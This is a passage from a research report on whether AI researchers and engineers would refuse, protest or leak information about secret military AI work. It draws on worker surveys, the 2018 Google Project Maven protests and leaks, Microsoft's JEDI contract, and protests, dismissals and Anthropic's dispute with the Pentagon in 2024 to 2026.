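Zhang and colleagues got much stronger responses. They asked only researchers who opposed a given type of work what they would do if their own organization took it on. Of those who opposed lethal autonomous weapons, 75 percent said they would avoid the project, 42 percent said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1 percent said they would do nothing. Of everyone asked about these weapons, whether or not they opposed them, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to and 25 percent said they would speak out to the media or online.

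Several differences could explain why respondents rarely chose resignation in one survey but often chose it in the other. An augmented-reality headset leaves the decision to shoot with a soldier, while an autonomous weapon does not. Most of the researchers worked at universities, where military contracts are less central to the employer's business and a professor may have more freedom to criticize the institution. The researchers also lived in many countries. The wording matters too, because both questionnaires put resigning and threatening to resign in one option, and threatening is much easier. No one has given the same scenario to both groups, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

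Both questionnaires also let people say they would speak out anonymously. This option came closest to disclosure, since a company's plan to bid for a contract might not be public and an anonymous critic could reveal it. But the critic might only give an opinion about something already in the news. Neither scenario involved a security clearance or a risk of prison, and neither questionnaire included a question about handing over documents or describing a project to a foreign inspector.

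### Foreign threats

If the loyalty view is right, a foreign threat should make AI workers more willing to help their government. Aiken and colleagues found some support for this, but mainly among people who already favored DOD work. Of the respondents with a positive view of that work, 40 percent said that a greater threat to the United States from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it. Only 9 percent of those with a negative view (3 of 33) said the same. The nature of the work mattered much more to this group, with 45 percent saying that administrative or other non-combat uses would make them more willing.

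This makes the threat more useful to a government for keeping supporters than for winning over critics. Keeping supporters may be enough for a secret program that can limit its recruiting to people who already approve. The finding is less helpful to a program that depends on a particular specialist who is a critic.

Most AI workers seem to believe that the threats are real. More than 75 percent of respondents in each of RAND's three groups regarded China and Russia as serious threats to the United States, and more than 66 percent called cyberattacks a critical threat. Zhang and colleagues found less concern about rivalry with China. They asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 AI issues over the following ten years, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers gave the risks from US-China competition 1.8, their lowest score for any issue, while the American public gave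 them 2.5. Zhang and colleagues warn that some researchers may have considered the risks serious but doubted that careful management would help.

Neither survey asked how respondents would feel if a rival were secretly breaking an AI treaty. That scenario might sway more people than a general warning about adversaries.

### Trust in governments and international bodies

Surveys offer some indirect evidence about whom AI workers might trust enough to tell about a secret program. Aiken and colleagues asked respondents how much they trusted various organizations to develop AI in the public interest. More than 75 percent had at least a fair amount of trust in their own employer and in academia, but only a minority had that much trust in the US government or the US military. Respondents trusted international organizations and the European Union more than either.

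Researchers in the survey by Zhang and colleagues showed the same preference. On a trust scale from 0 to 3, those who worked in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.7, below the score for "not too much trust." The American public gave it about 1.6. The full sample of researchers gave the United Nations 1.7 and the European Union 2.0. The public gave the United Nations 1.1.

These scores are mildly encouraging for proposals that rely on international inspectors. A researcher who trusts the United Nations more than the Pentagon might find it easier than an average citizen would to talk to an inspector. However, the questions were about developing AI, not receiving secrets, and the people who trust the military least are probably the least likely to work for it.

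RAND's respondents had little trust in leaders of any kind, and they trusted the chief executives of technology companies almost as little as they trusted elected officials or the heads of federal agencies. This appears to conflict with the high trust in employers that Aiken and colleagues report, but a person can believe that their company will develop AI responsibly and still think poorly of the people who run large corporations. Distrust of leaders could make workers more likely to disclose information, because they would give less weight to official assurances. It could also discourage them from reporting concerns to a manager or a member of Congress, since they might expect nothing to come of it.

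### Secrecy and what workers know

Many AI workers would not know enough about their projects' funding to object to it. Only 17 percent of the people who answered Aiken and colleagues' question on funding always knew who paid for their projects, and 31 percent knew more than half the time. When they did know, 56 percent considered the source at least moderately important in deciding whether to take part. According to federal contracting records, 63 percent of respondents worked at companies that had held a DOD contract since 2015, but just over half reported ever having worked for an employer with one. Some may not have known about their employers' contracts.

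All of this was at ordinary companies, where nobody had imposed need-to-know rules.

Clearance and classification requirements were among the more common objections to DOD work in the survey by Aiken and colleagues, along with paperwork and limits on publishing. People with a positive view of DOD work were more likely to mention clearances, while only 1 of the 17 people with a negative view did. This suggests that respondents saw the rules mainly as a nuisance, and perhaps not as a moral problem. In the space for other comments, one person asked for projects without clearance requirements, while another wrote that a project would be more attractive if it would "Never Become Public."

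Academic researchers care more about openness as a principle. Of those who answered Zhang and colleagues' survey, 84 percent thought that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods. Only 22 percent thought the trained model must always be shared, and 59 percent supported a review of possible harms before publication, so they did not oppose all secrecy. A classified program would forbid even the high-level description, which might deter some academics from joining, but the survey answers are weak evidence that those who joined would break the rules.

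### Surveys since 2021

No known survey from 2024 to 2026 asks AI workers comparable questions about military work, secrecy or government control. Research on the subject has long been scarce. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) says that research on whether ethical concerns keep commercial AI firms from working with DOD is limited and mostly anecdotal. It identifies only one contemporary study of the question, and the paper's own survey data date from around 2020.

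Recent surveys on related subjects have covered people other than AI workers. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners about the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Their views matter for policy, but these practitioners are more the potential customers of a national program than the engineers who would build it.

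The most relevant effort is an anonymous survey by AIWI, the whistleblower support group, and Coventry University. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers the concerns they might raise, the barriers to speaking up and the channels for disclosure. AIWI includes trivial questions that only employees could answer, to keep out impostors without asking for names. It plans to publish a report, but even with a good response, the report would mainly describe how people raise concerns about companies, because the announced topics do not include classified work.

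Interviews give a preliminary idea of what such a survey might find. *Call on AI companies: publish your whistleblowing policies* reports interviews in which current and former insiders at frontier AI companies said that many employees do not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected subtle consequences for using them, though not dismissal. Interviews cannot show how common these opinions are, and people with a complaint may be more willing to talk.

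Some companies may also dislike outsiders questioning their employees. An AIWI campaign asked a technology company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels, and according to Transformer, an AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. A survey about leaking state secrets would be much harder to run, because any honest answer could harm the respondent's career or clearance, and a government employer would have good reason to investigate who was asking. DOD's application for the RAND survey stated that the survey contained no sensitive questions, which was probably one reason it could go ahead.

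### Response rates, small groups and changed politics

CSET has published two conflicting descriptions of its survey. Aiken and colleagues report 160 replies to roughly 4,000 emails, a response rate of 4 percent, or 3 percent without partial responses. CSET's later comparison with RAND gives 164 replies and a rate of 1.4 percent, which would imply about 11,700 invitations. It also dates the survey to 2019, when CSET had held only its focus groups. CSET does not explain the differences, and the later text refers readers to the original report for the method. The original figures are more credible because Aiken and colleagues show how they calculated them. In both versions, at least 95 percent of the people CSET contacted did not reply.

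RAND's response rate of 1.1 percent implies that it contacted more than 100,000 people. When such a small share responds, the result depends heavily on who chose to reply. People who despise the Pentagon might ignore a survey that it paid for, or they might welcome the chance to complain. RAND disclosed the sponsor at least in the focus groups that accompanied the survey, for which it prepared a script naming the Pentagon's AI center. Aiken and colleagues removed the words "defense" and "security" from one version of their invitation and saw no discernible difference in the response rate. This suggests that the topic did not drive many people away, but it cannot show that those who answered held typical opinions.

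Zhang and colleagues got a higher response rate, 17 percent, helped by offering a one-in-ten chance of a $250 gift card. They also compared respondents with a sample of non-respondents. Respondents were more likely to work in academia (80 percent against 68 percent) and had fewer citations. The survey is therefore weaker evidence about senior researchers and people in industry, whom a national program would probably want most.

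The experimental groups were also small. The 42 percent who were willing to work on the US battlefield project were 8 people out of 19. Even if those 19 had been a random sample, by a standard calculation the true share in a larger population could lie anywhere from about 23 to 64 percent. For US disaster relief, 18 people out of 21 were willing, which gives a range from about 65 to 95 percent. The experiment is good evidence that people prefer humanitarian projects to battlefield ones, but it gives only a rough idea of how many would refuse battlefield work.

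The surveys all came before ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and AI companies have since become regular suppliers to the US military. The invasion may have made defense work more respectable, while better AI has made autonomous weapons and mass surveillance more practical. Workers have continued to object, and in 2026 nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits on military AI*. The letter cannot replace a new survey because the number of signatures does not show what other employees thought.

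### From stated intention to action

CSET's survey asked about willingness to work on projects, so it measured intentions, and only a real project can show whether people would act on them. CSET's later comparison therefore overstates the difference between the two surveys when it describes its own as a measure of behavior and RAND's as a measure of attitudes.

In their one question about the past, Aiken and colleagues asked whether concerns about working with DOD had ever affected people's decisions. Such concerns had most often influenced where people worked or which projects they took, and less often whether they spoke out or tried to persuade others. These answers rely on memory, but they match what respondents who objected to a battlefield contract said they would do, which was mostly to avoid the work rather than campaign against it.

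*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) collected 129 responses from computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States who were looking for work. The survey asked which companies they had applied to, and only later whether they minded their labor serving military purposes. When the answers seemed to conflict, it asked for an explanation. Most students cared more about pay, location and workplace culture than about ethical issues. Many with ethical concerns justified their applications by the difficulty of finding an employer with a clean record or by the need for money; one would accept "an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness.

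The students were not yet AI workers, and the test for a conflict was fairly strict. A student who strongly opposed military work could be counted as having a conflict for applying to Alphabet or Amazon, where most jobs have nothing to do with weapons. An experienced AI researcher also has more savings and job offers than a new graduate, which makes it easier to act on a principle. Still, the study compares people's beliefs with something they did, which the three older surveys mostly could not do.

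In *To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange measured the gap more directly for whistleblowing. An experimenter asked students to write a message urging other students to join a plainly unethical study. The students could refuse, and could also report the experimenter to a research committee. When the psychologists described this situation to a separate group, about 65 percent predicted that they would report him. Of the 149 students who faced it, about 9 percent did, while about 77 percent wrote the message. They risked almost nothing by reporting, so fear of punishment cannot explain much of the difference.

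That result is a reason to think that fewer researchers would speak out publicly about autonomous weapons than the 25 percent who told Zhang and colleagues they would, but it does not show how many fewer. The students had a few minutes to decide, in front of an authority figure. An AI worker on a secret program would have months to think and much more to lose. Survey respondents can choose public protest without considering the consequences. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, whistleblowing harmed the career prospects of about half of the whistleblowers, and four received death threats. Only 13 percent reported anonymously.

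Stated intentions could also understate how strongly workers would react. The survey scenarios described lawful research that an employer had openly decided to pursue, and a worker might react more strongly if they discovered that a project was illegal or could kill millions of people.

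## The 2018 Project Maven protests at Google

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against their company's part in Project Maven, a DOD program to analyze drone video. About a dozen resigned, insiders leaked internal information to reporters, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Unlike the surveys, the case shows what AI workers did about a real military project. The leaks are better evidence about disclosure than the petition is, because Google and DOD had kept the company's role quiet.

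### The contract

DOD set up Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Software would find vehicles, people and other objects in the footage and flag them for an analyst. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* reports that the initial aim was to recognize up to 38 categories of object, and that Maven let DOD track individuals as they came and went from different places. By December 2017 the military was reportedly using it against the Islamic State.

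Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a government contractor. This kept Google's name off the main contract, and the terms ruled out press releases unless both sides agreed. Google supplied technical help and TensorFlow, its free machine-learning software. Google's defenders pointed out that anyone could download TensorFlow. Kate Conger, one of the reporters who broke the story, told On the Media that this argument was something of a red herring, because Google had accepted millions of dollars and was helping the Defense Department make the software work.

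### How the contract became public

Some employees objected for months before most of their colleagues had heard of Maven. An organizer who used the pseudonym Kim told the writer Ben Tarnoff that dissent began around September 2017 and that at least a dozen teams knew about the project by January 2018. A group of objectors first raised concerns through official channels and with Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud. According to Kim, the human resources and ethics compliance teams dismissed their concerns, so the group described the project on Google's internal social network. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) also reports that senior engineers had complained internally before an employee wrote an unsanctioned post. A magazine extract on the AI Now Institute's website says that an internal blog post by the engineer Liz Fong-Jones spread the concern to more employees.

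Conger and Cameron published their story on Google's work for Project Maven in March 2018, when the contract was about six months old. Details had spread on an internal mailing list about a week earlier. The reporters' sources asked for anonymity because Google had not authorized them to speak. The Defense Department declined to clarify Google's role.

Management tried to answer the objections at a company-wide meeting that month. A woman there said she had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work and asked how else employees could make themselves heard. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, replied that being allowed to ask the question was itself a way of being heard. Kim recalled that nearly everyone who heard the reply found it tone deaf, and that signatures on a new protest letter jumped after the meeting.

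### The letter and the resignations

The letter, addressed to chief executive Sundar Pichai, began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signatories asked Pichai to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Someone gave the letter to *The New York Times*, which reported on April 4 that more than 3,100 employees had signed, including dozens of senior engineers.

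Google replied that its work was "specifically scoped to be for non-offensive purposes" and used open-source software and only unclassified data, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). However, a *Times* article reprinted in Bend Bulletin's *Google will not renew Pentagon contract for AI* (2018) reported that some drones rely on this kind of image analysis to identify people for missile strikes. Software that only flags objects for review can therefore still contribute to an attack.

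Later counts of the signatures range from about 4,000 to nearly 5,000. A Reuters report, Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* (2018), gives more than 4,600, along with at least 13 resignations and more than 700 members of an online group called Maven Conscientious Objectors. Tarnoff wrote that dozens had resigned, but most reports from the time put the number at about a dozen. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had 85,050 employees at the end of March 2018, which gives these approximate shares:

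| Action | Employees | Share of Alphabet's workforce |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the letter by April 4 | 3,100 | 3.6% |
| Signed by the start of June | 4,600 | 5.4% |
| Joined the objectors' online group | 700 | 0.8% |
| Resigned in protest | 13 | 0.015% |

The workforce figure includes Alphabet's smaller companies but excludes temporary and contract workers. It also includes salespeople, lawyers and others who did not build AI, so the share of AI workers who signed could have been considerably higher. Employees who did not sign may have approved of Maven, been indifferent, been afraid to sign, or not known about the letter.

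About 0.3 percent of the signatories resigned, far below the 42 percent of autonomous-weapons opponents in the survey by Zhang and colleagues who said they would resign or threaten to. The figures are not directly comparable, because Maven was not an autonomous weapon and nobody counted the Google employees who threatened to leave or left without giving a reason. Google also gave way within three months of the first press reports, perhaps before some objectors felt they had to decide whether to resign. Even so, the gap suggests that stated intentions to resign poorly predict how many people will do so.

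### Google's withdrawal and its AI principles

On June 1 Greene told cloud staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that "there will be no follow-on to Maven," according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). This only partly met the employees' first demand, which was to cancel the project immediately, because Google kept working for DOD until the contract ran out.

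Six days later, Google published its *AI Principles*. They ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so, as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The reference to a main purpose left room for argument, because software that labels objects in video has many uses. *Fortune* called the pledge vague in its headline, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018). On the day the principles came out, Greene (2018) assured customers in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* that Google would still support the government, the military and veterans within the new limits. Google removed the explicit pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025.

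### What insiders disclosed

The first disclosure was that Google was working on Maven. DOD had announced the program, but neither DOD nor Google had announced Google's part in it. The letter then gave outsiders the employees' description of the work as a customized surveillance engine that would track vehicles and other objects.

The most detailed leak came on May 31, the day before Google backed down. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) is based on emails from September 2017 between Google's defense sales team, its communications staff and Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud. Greene had told employees the contract was worth only $9 million, but in the emails Aileen Black of the sales team valued Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected spending to reach $250 million a year. The Intercept took the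 $250 million to be Google's future revenue, while the *Times* described it as the size of the whole project. Black's wording could support either reading.

In the emails, Black also wrote that Maven was directly related to DOD's plans to move its computing to the cloud, which became the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. According to Kim, managers had told staff that Maven was a one-off. Li warned her colleagues that news of the deal would be "red meat to the media." Black predicted that Google's role would eventually get out and suggested that the company announce it first, on its own terms.

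The Intercept also obtained an internal timeline, which showed that a Google team had visited Beale Air Force Base in California in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the software. Engineers were working with the military to refine the product and its user interface, and were considering how to handle more difficult uses. This undercut management's assurance, as reported by Kim, that Google was building nothing custom for DOD.

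Reuters saw notes from a Maven kickoff meeting that were posted on the objectors' online forum, so someone with access had apparently shown the forum to a reporter. Reuters also reviewed a recording of a staff meeting. The leaks continued after the protest ended. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a senior vice president, told staff that another technology company would take over Google's work on Maven and run part of it on Google's basic cloud service.

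Some of the information that embarrassed Google came from the government. Kim said an April article in *Defense One*, which linked Maven to JEDI, drew on conversations with Pentagon officials. This makes it difficult to tell how much outsiders would have learned from Google's employees alone.

None of these reports identified any of the leaked material as classified. Google said its models used only unclassified data, and Conger and Cameron noted that the company, unlike Amazon and Microsoft, had no cloud product for holding secret information at the time. Black thought outsiders could learn about the contracting process through a freedom of information request. The leakers probably broke their confidentiality agreements with Google, making the disclosures unauthorized, but they risked being fired or sued rather than imprisoned.

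Google is not known to have dismissed or sued anyone over the Maven leaks. It may never have identified the leakers, or it may have dealt with them quietly. In April 2019 two activists, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliating against them, and the company denied it. Whittaker had opposed Maven, but their complaints concerned later events, mainly a walkout over sexual harassment that they had helped to organize.

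Many employees disapproved of leaking even when protest was common at the company. Kowitt reports that talking to the press without approval had once made an employee a pariah at Google. Fong-Jones had broken this taboo in January 2018 to discuss harassment at work, but still opposed leaks about products, partly because they gave managers a reason to share less. At a company meeting that August, someone relayed the discussion to a *Times* reporter as it happened. An employee stood up and swore at the unknown leaker, and colleagues applauded.

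Leaks nonetheless make up a good part of the public record of dissent at large technology companies. Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, counted 153 worker actions at Google and Microsoft reported in US newspapers from the 1980s to March 2025. Of these, 33 were anonymous leaks or whistleblowing to the media, and another 33 were petitions or other mild internal protests. Newspapers are much more likely to hear about a leak than about an internal petition, so the true proportion of leaks is probably lower. The counts also don't show how many workers each action represents, which may be only one for a leak and thousands for a petition.

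Maven supports the conscience view in one respect, because insiders shared their opinions and also revealed facts their employer wanted to keep private. It is weaker evidence about people who face prison for disclosure. At least a dozen teams also knew about the contract, and nobody can calculate what share of those who knew talked to reporters.

### Why employees objected

Many engineers feared the software would help select people to kill. Some also saw it as a step toward machines making that decision. The *Times* reported that many of Google's top AI researchers worried the contract was a first step toward using AI for lethal purposes. Peter Asaro, a scholar who campaigns against autonomous weapons, wrote in *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped* that more than 700 academic researchers had joined him and his coauthors in supporting the employees. They also urged Google's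 executives to back a treaty banning autonomous weapons.

Other objections were more about Google itself. The signatories argued that the contract conflicted with the company's core values and would make it harder to recruit. They also argued that Google could not hand moral responsibility for its technology to third parties, according to extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have supported later stages of Maven, resigned. She told Kowitt that the project felt like a betrayal, because she had joined a company that organized information and had not expected to help build drones that kill.

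Distrust of the US military was partly related to nationality. Kim said that many supporters came from parts of the world where American forces had been very destructive. A newspaper column arguing that Maven served American security failed to impress even some employees who did not want to cancel the contract. A secret national program could avoid much of this opposition by hiring only citizens with clearances.

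Employees also resented how Google had made the decision. At one of three special meetings on Maven, a woman who had worked at Google for 13 years said she no longer trusted its leaders and asked why they had not consulted staff. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) relays similar complaints from people who left, including one who was dissatisfied with how managers treated colleagues' concerns. Kim thought the discovery of misleading statements damaged management as much as any of the organizers' tactics.

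Concern about AI safety played a small part by comparison. Some objectors pointed to the risks of using an immature technology in lethal situations, and the letter mentioned public fears of biased and weaponized AI. These worries were about the technology's reliability and how people would use it. Neither of the letter's demands addressed the risk of very capable AI systems escaping human control, the danger that most AI treaty proposals are meant to prevent. Maven therefore offers little evidence on whether that fear would drive someone to expose a secret program. Anger at being misled seems more likely to arise in such a program too, since an employee could discover that officials had lied about its purpose.

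### Microsoft and the JEDI contract

A few months later, Microsoft employees opposed a much larger military contract, JEDI, but failed to stop it. In October 2018 a group of them published an anonymous open letter that asked the company not to bid and complained that secrecy around the contract made it hard to know what they would be building. The group did not say how many people had signed, so no one can compare the share of employees who signed at Microsoft with the share at Google.

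Microsoft bid anyway. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the company would continue to supply the armed forces and that employees with objections could ask to work on something else. DOD awarded Microsoft the contract in October 2019 but canceled it in July 2021, after a long legal dispute with Amazon and for reasons unrelated to employee dissent.

Microsoft responded in much the same way in 2019, when employees objected to a contract to supply the Army with augmented-reality headsets. Chief executive Satya Nadella said the company was happy to discuss the matter with them but had made a principled decision not to withhold technology from elected governments, Marketplace (2019) reported.

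JEDI was harder for employees to oppose than Maven. It was worth hundreds of times more than Google's initial share of Maven, and it covered ordinary services such as email as well as AI. Conger pointed out that it is easier to argue against using AI in decisions about killing than against giving the military reliable email. The competition was also public, so employees had no hidden contract to reveal and no false statements to expose. Google's founders had encouraged staff to question management, while Microsoft's leaders openly defended military work and offered objectors a way to avoid it. Such an offer could also suit a secret program, because the most uncomfortable employees would leave it without a confrontation, though they would have some idea of what they had been asked to do.

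Google dropped out of the JEDI competition in October 2018. The company said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it lacked. The principles may therefore have lost Google a chance at a far bigger contract than Maven, but without those certifications it might not have won anyway.

### Did the protest stop a state project?

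Many of the organizers saw Maven as proof of their power. Kim rejected the argument that someone else would build the technology if Google did not, arguing that a refusal at one company encourages workers at others to refuse too. Pichai played down the organizers' influence, saying later in 2018 that Google was not run "by referendum" and that he had listened to the people actually building AI. The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, since leading AI researchers were among the critics.

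The employees stopped only Google's direct role in Maven. DOD added $100 million to the project's budget a month after the news broke, and other contractors kept working on it. One was Clarifai, a smaller AI company, and former employees told NPR that its office grew tense. According to KQED, many staff were comfortable with the project, while others resented its secrecy or found it morally troubling. Clarifai's chief executive publicly defended the work.

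The leaks still gave the public a fairly full picture of Google's role. Under an AI treaty, similar leaks about a secret program might be enough to prompt an inspection, even if no engineer refused to work.

The protest also had unusual advantages. Leading AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs, and a few employees added to the pressure by refusing to interview job candidates. Objectors could find one another quickly through internal mailing lists and forums, and no secrecy law prevented them from discussing the contract. Giving up the contract cost Google little in the short run, because $15 million over 18 months was less than 0.01 percent of its annual revenue. Kowitt found that workers at Apple, Facebook and Oracle, who were also well paid, were still mostly following the company line in 2019.

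Critics said that a small minority had imposed its politics on everyone else. Fortune (2021) quotes a speaker at the Aspen Security Forum who claimed that Google's military veterans and their families outnumbered the protesters. The surveys suggest that the protesters did view military work less favorably than most AI workers. But the number of veterans does not show what they thought of Maven, and a disclosure requires far fewer people than a successful protest.

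Employers have since made such protests more difficult. Laura Nolan told *Fortune* that Google shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists after Maven (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Abdalla finds that successes like Maven have become rarer, partly because companies retaliate more and sign contracts that prevent them from canceling under pressure from workers. These changes make it harder to organize a petition, but they do less to stop one person from contacting a reporter. They could make leaks more likely, since the Google objectors of 2017 went to their managers and then their colleagues before the story reached the press.

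## Protests over military AI contracts since 2024

Since 2024, AI workers protesting military contracts have won much less than the Google employees who ended their company's part in Project Maven. Google and Microsoft dismissed dozens of people who protested over work for Israel, and in April 2026 Google signed a classified agreement with DOD while hundreds of its staff were asking it not to. Most objectors signed letters, and a few resigned. Leaks to the press mainly revealed contracts and negotiations, but one in 2025 revealed how an intelligence agency was using Microsoft's cloud.

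### Dismissals at Google and Microsoft

Google and Amazon have supplied cloud computing and AI tools to the Israeli government since 2021 under Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion. Google maintained that Nimbus was not aimed at classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. Employees who doubted this joined outside activists in the No Tech for Apartheid campaign. On April 16, 2024, some of them occupied parts of Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine people.

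Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and more over the following week. The organizers put the total at about 50. Google said it dismissed the employees for their conduct during the protest, accusing them of taking over office space, defacing property and physically impeding colleagues. It said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed was involved. The organizers said some had only been bystanders, and former employees filed a complaint with the federal agency that handles labor disputes.

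Microsoft engineer Hossam Nasr had not known that Azure, the cloud service he worked on, supplied AI tools to Israel's military, according to In These Times' *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. He helped start the staff group No Azure for Apartheid, and in October 2024 he organized a vigil on the company's campus for people killed in Gaza. Microsoft fired him by phone the next day, along with his colleague Abdo Mohamed, and said only that it had followed internal policy.

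Microsoft fired at least six more protesters in 2025. In April it fired an engineer who had interrupted its 50th anniversary event, saying she had designed her misconduct to cause maximum disruption. A second engineer who interrupted the event had already given notice, and Microsoft made her leave at once. In May it fired a man who had interrupted a speech by its chief executive, Satya Nadella. In August it fired four more people after protests that included an encampment on campus and a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. The company cited serious breaches of its policies.

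Neither company said it was punishing anyone for an opinion. In May 2024 about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5 percent of the lab, signed an internal letter asking Google to drop its military customers. Google is not known to have dismissed any of them for signing. Signing a letter still seems much safer than occupying an office, though managers have some discretion over what counts as disruption.

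The Microsoft campaign's biggest success followed a leak. In August 2025 *The Guardian* and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli military intelligence. Microsoft had announced in May that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza, but in September, after a second review, it cut off some of the services the unit was using. Smith thanked *The Guardian* because some of its sources were outside Microsoft and had information the company could not see without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

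The protests were at their height when the story came out, so they may have contributed to that decision. But the leak supplied facts that a year of vigils and interruptions had not. Of the cases in this period, the leak also comes closest to exposing a secret state program, and people from an intelligence service took part in it. It is not known how many of the 11 sources built AI systems.

### Google's weapons pledge and the DeepMind union

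On February 4, 2025, Google removed its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. The update cited global competition in AI and called for companies and governments to cooperate on national security, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

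The change was especially sensitive at DeepMind. Its founders had sold the company to Google in 2014 on the understanding that its technology would not serve military purposes. In 2018 Hassabis also signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. When an interviewer later asked whether he had compromised, Hassabis said that the world had become more dangerous but that the principles had not changed, and that they had always required a project's benefits to substantially outweigh its risks. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist, rejects this in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He sees a principle as something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later.

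In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London were seeking to organize with the Communication Workers Union, partly because of the dropped pledge and Google's work for Israel. British law can compel an employer to recognize a union that has enough support, but only to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind would not have to negotiate about its customers, although a recognized union would make it easier for staff to raise objections together.

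A union could also give a worried employee someone outside the company to talk to. This would help little in a secret American program, which would probably hire few people in London.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The largest conflict of 2026 began with a refusal by Anthropic rather than a staff protest. The company was an early and willing military supplier, and its model Claude was the first frontier system on the government's classified networks, as Vincent (2026) recounts in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred them from using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

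In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth publicly declared the company a supply-chain risk the next day and made the formal determination on March 3. On March 6 the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Nolan (2026) writes in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that the government had previously applied the label only to foreign companies.

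Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company over the summer, finding that the government had retaliated against it. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled against Anthropic 2–1. The majority held that DOD had ample support for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Vincent reports that 17 former officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, have asked the full court to rehear the case. They argue that the appeals court has exclusive authority over such designations, so its ruling now applies nationwide.

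Anthropic filed its own request for a rehearing on October 13, and the court had not ruled on it by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

The dispute is only indirect evidence about individual workers. Anthropic's executives made the decision, so its employees did not have to defy them. The company disclosed the terms it was refusing to sign, not what the military had done with Claude. But the case shows how heavily the government can penalize a supplier over contract terms, even when no secrecy law is involved. Other employers now have a reason to resist their own staff's demands, because they could lose far more than a single contract by giving in. Nolan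 notes that Google can cite such legal and business risks to defend its own agreement.

### Letters from staff at rival companies

While Anthropic was negotiating, employees of its competitors began organizing to support it. Their main letter, "We Will Not Be Divided," urged Google and OpenAI to keep refusing to let DOD use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported an early count of 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. The final count was close to 1,000.

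The letter had a strategic purpose as well as a moral one. According to TechRadar, its writers believed that DOD was playing the companies against each other by making each one fear that the others would give in. Publishing the names would let staff see where their counterparts at other companies stood. But only about half of the early signatories were willing to be named, even though their own companies had publicly endorsed the letter's position or not yet rejected it. Presumably fewer would put their names to the disclosure of a secret.

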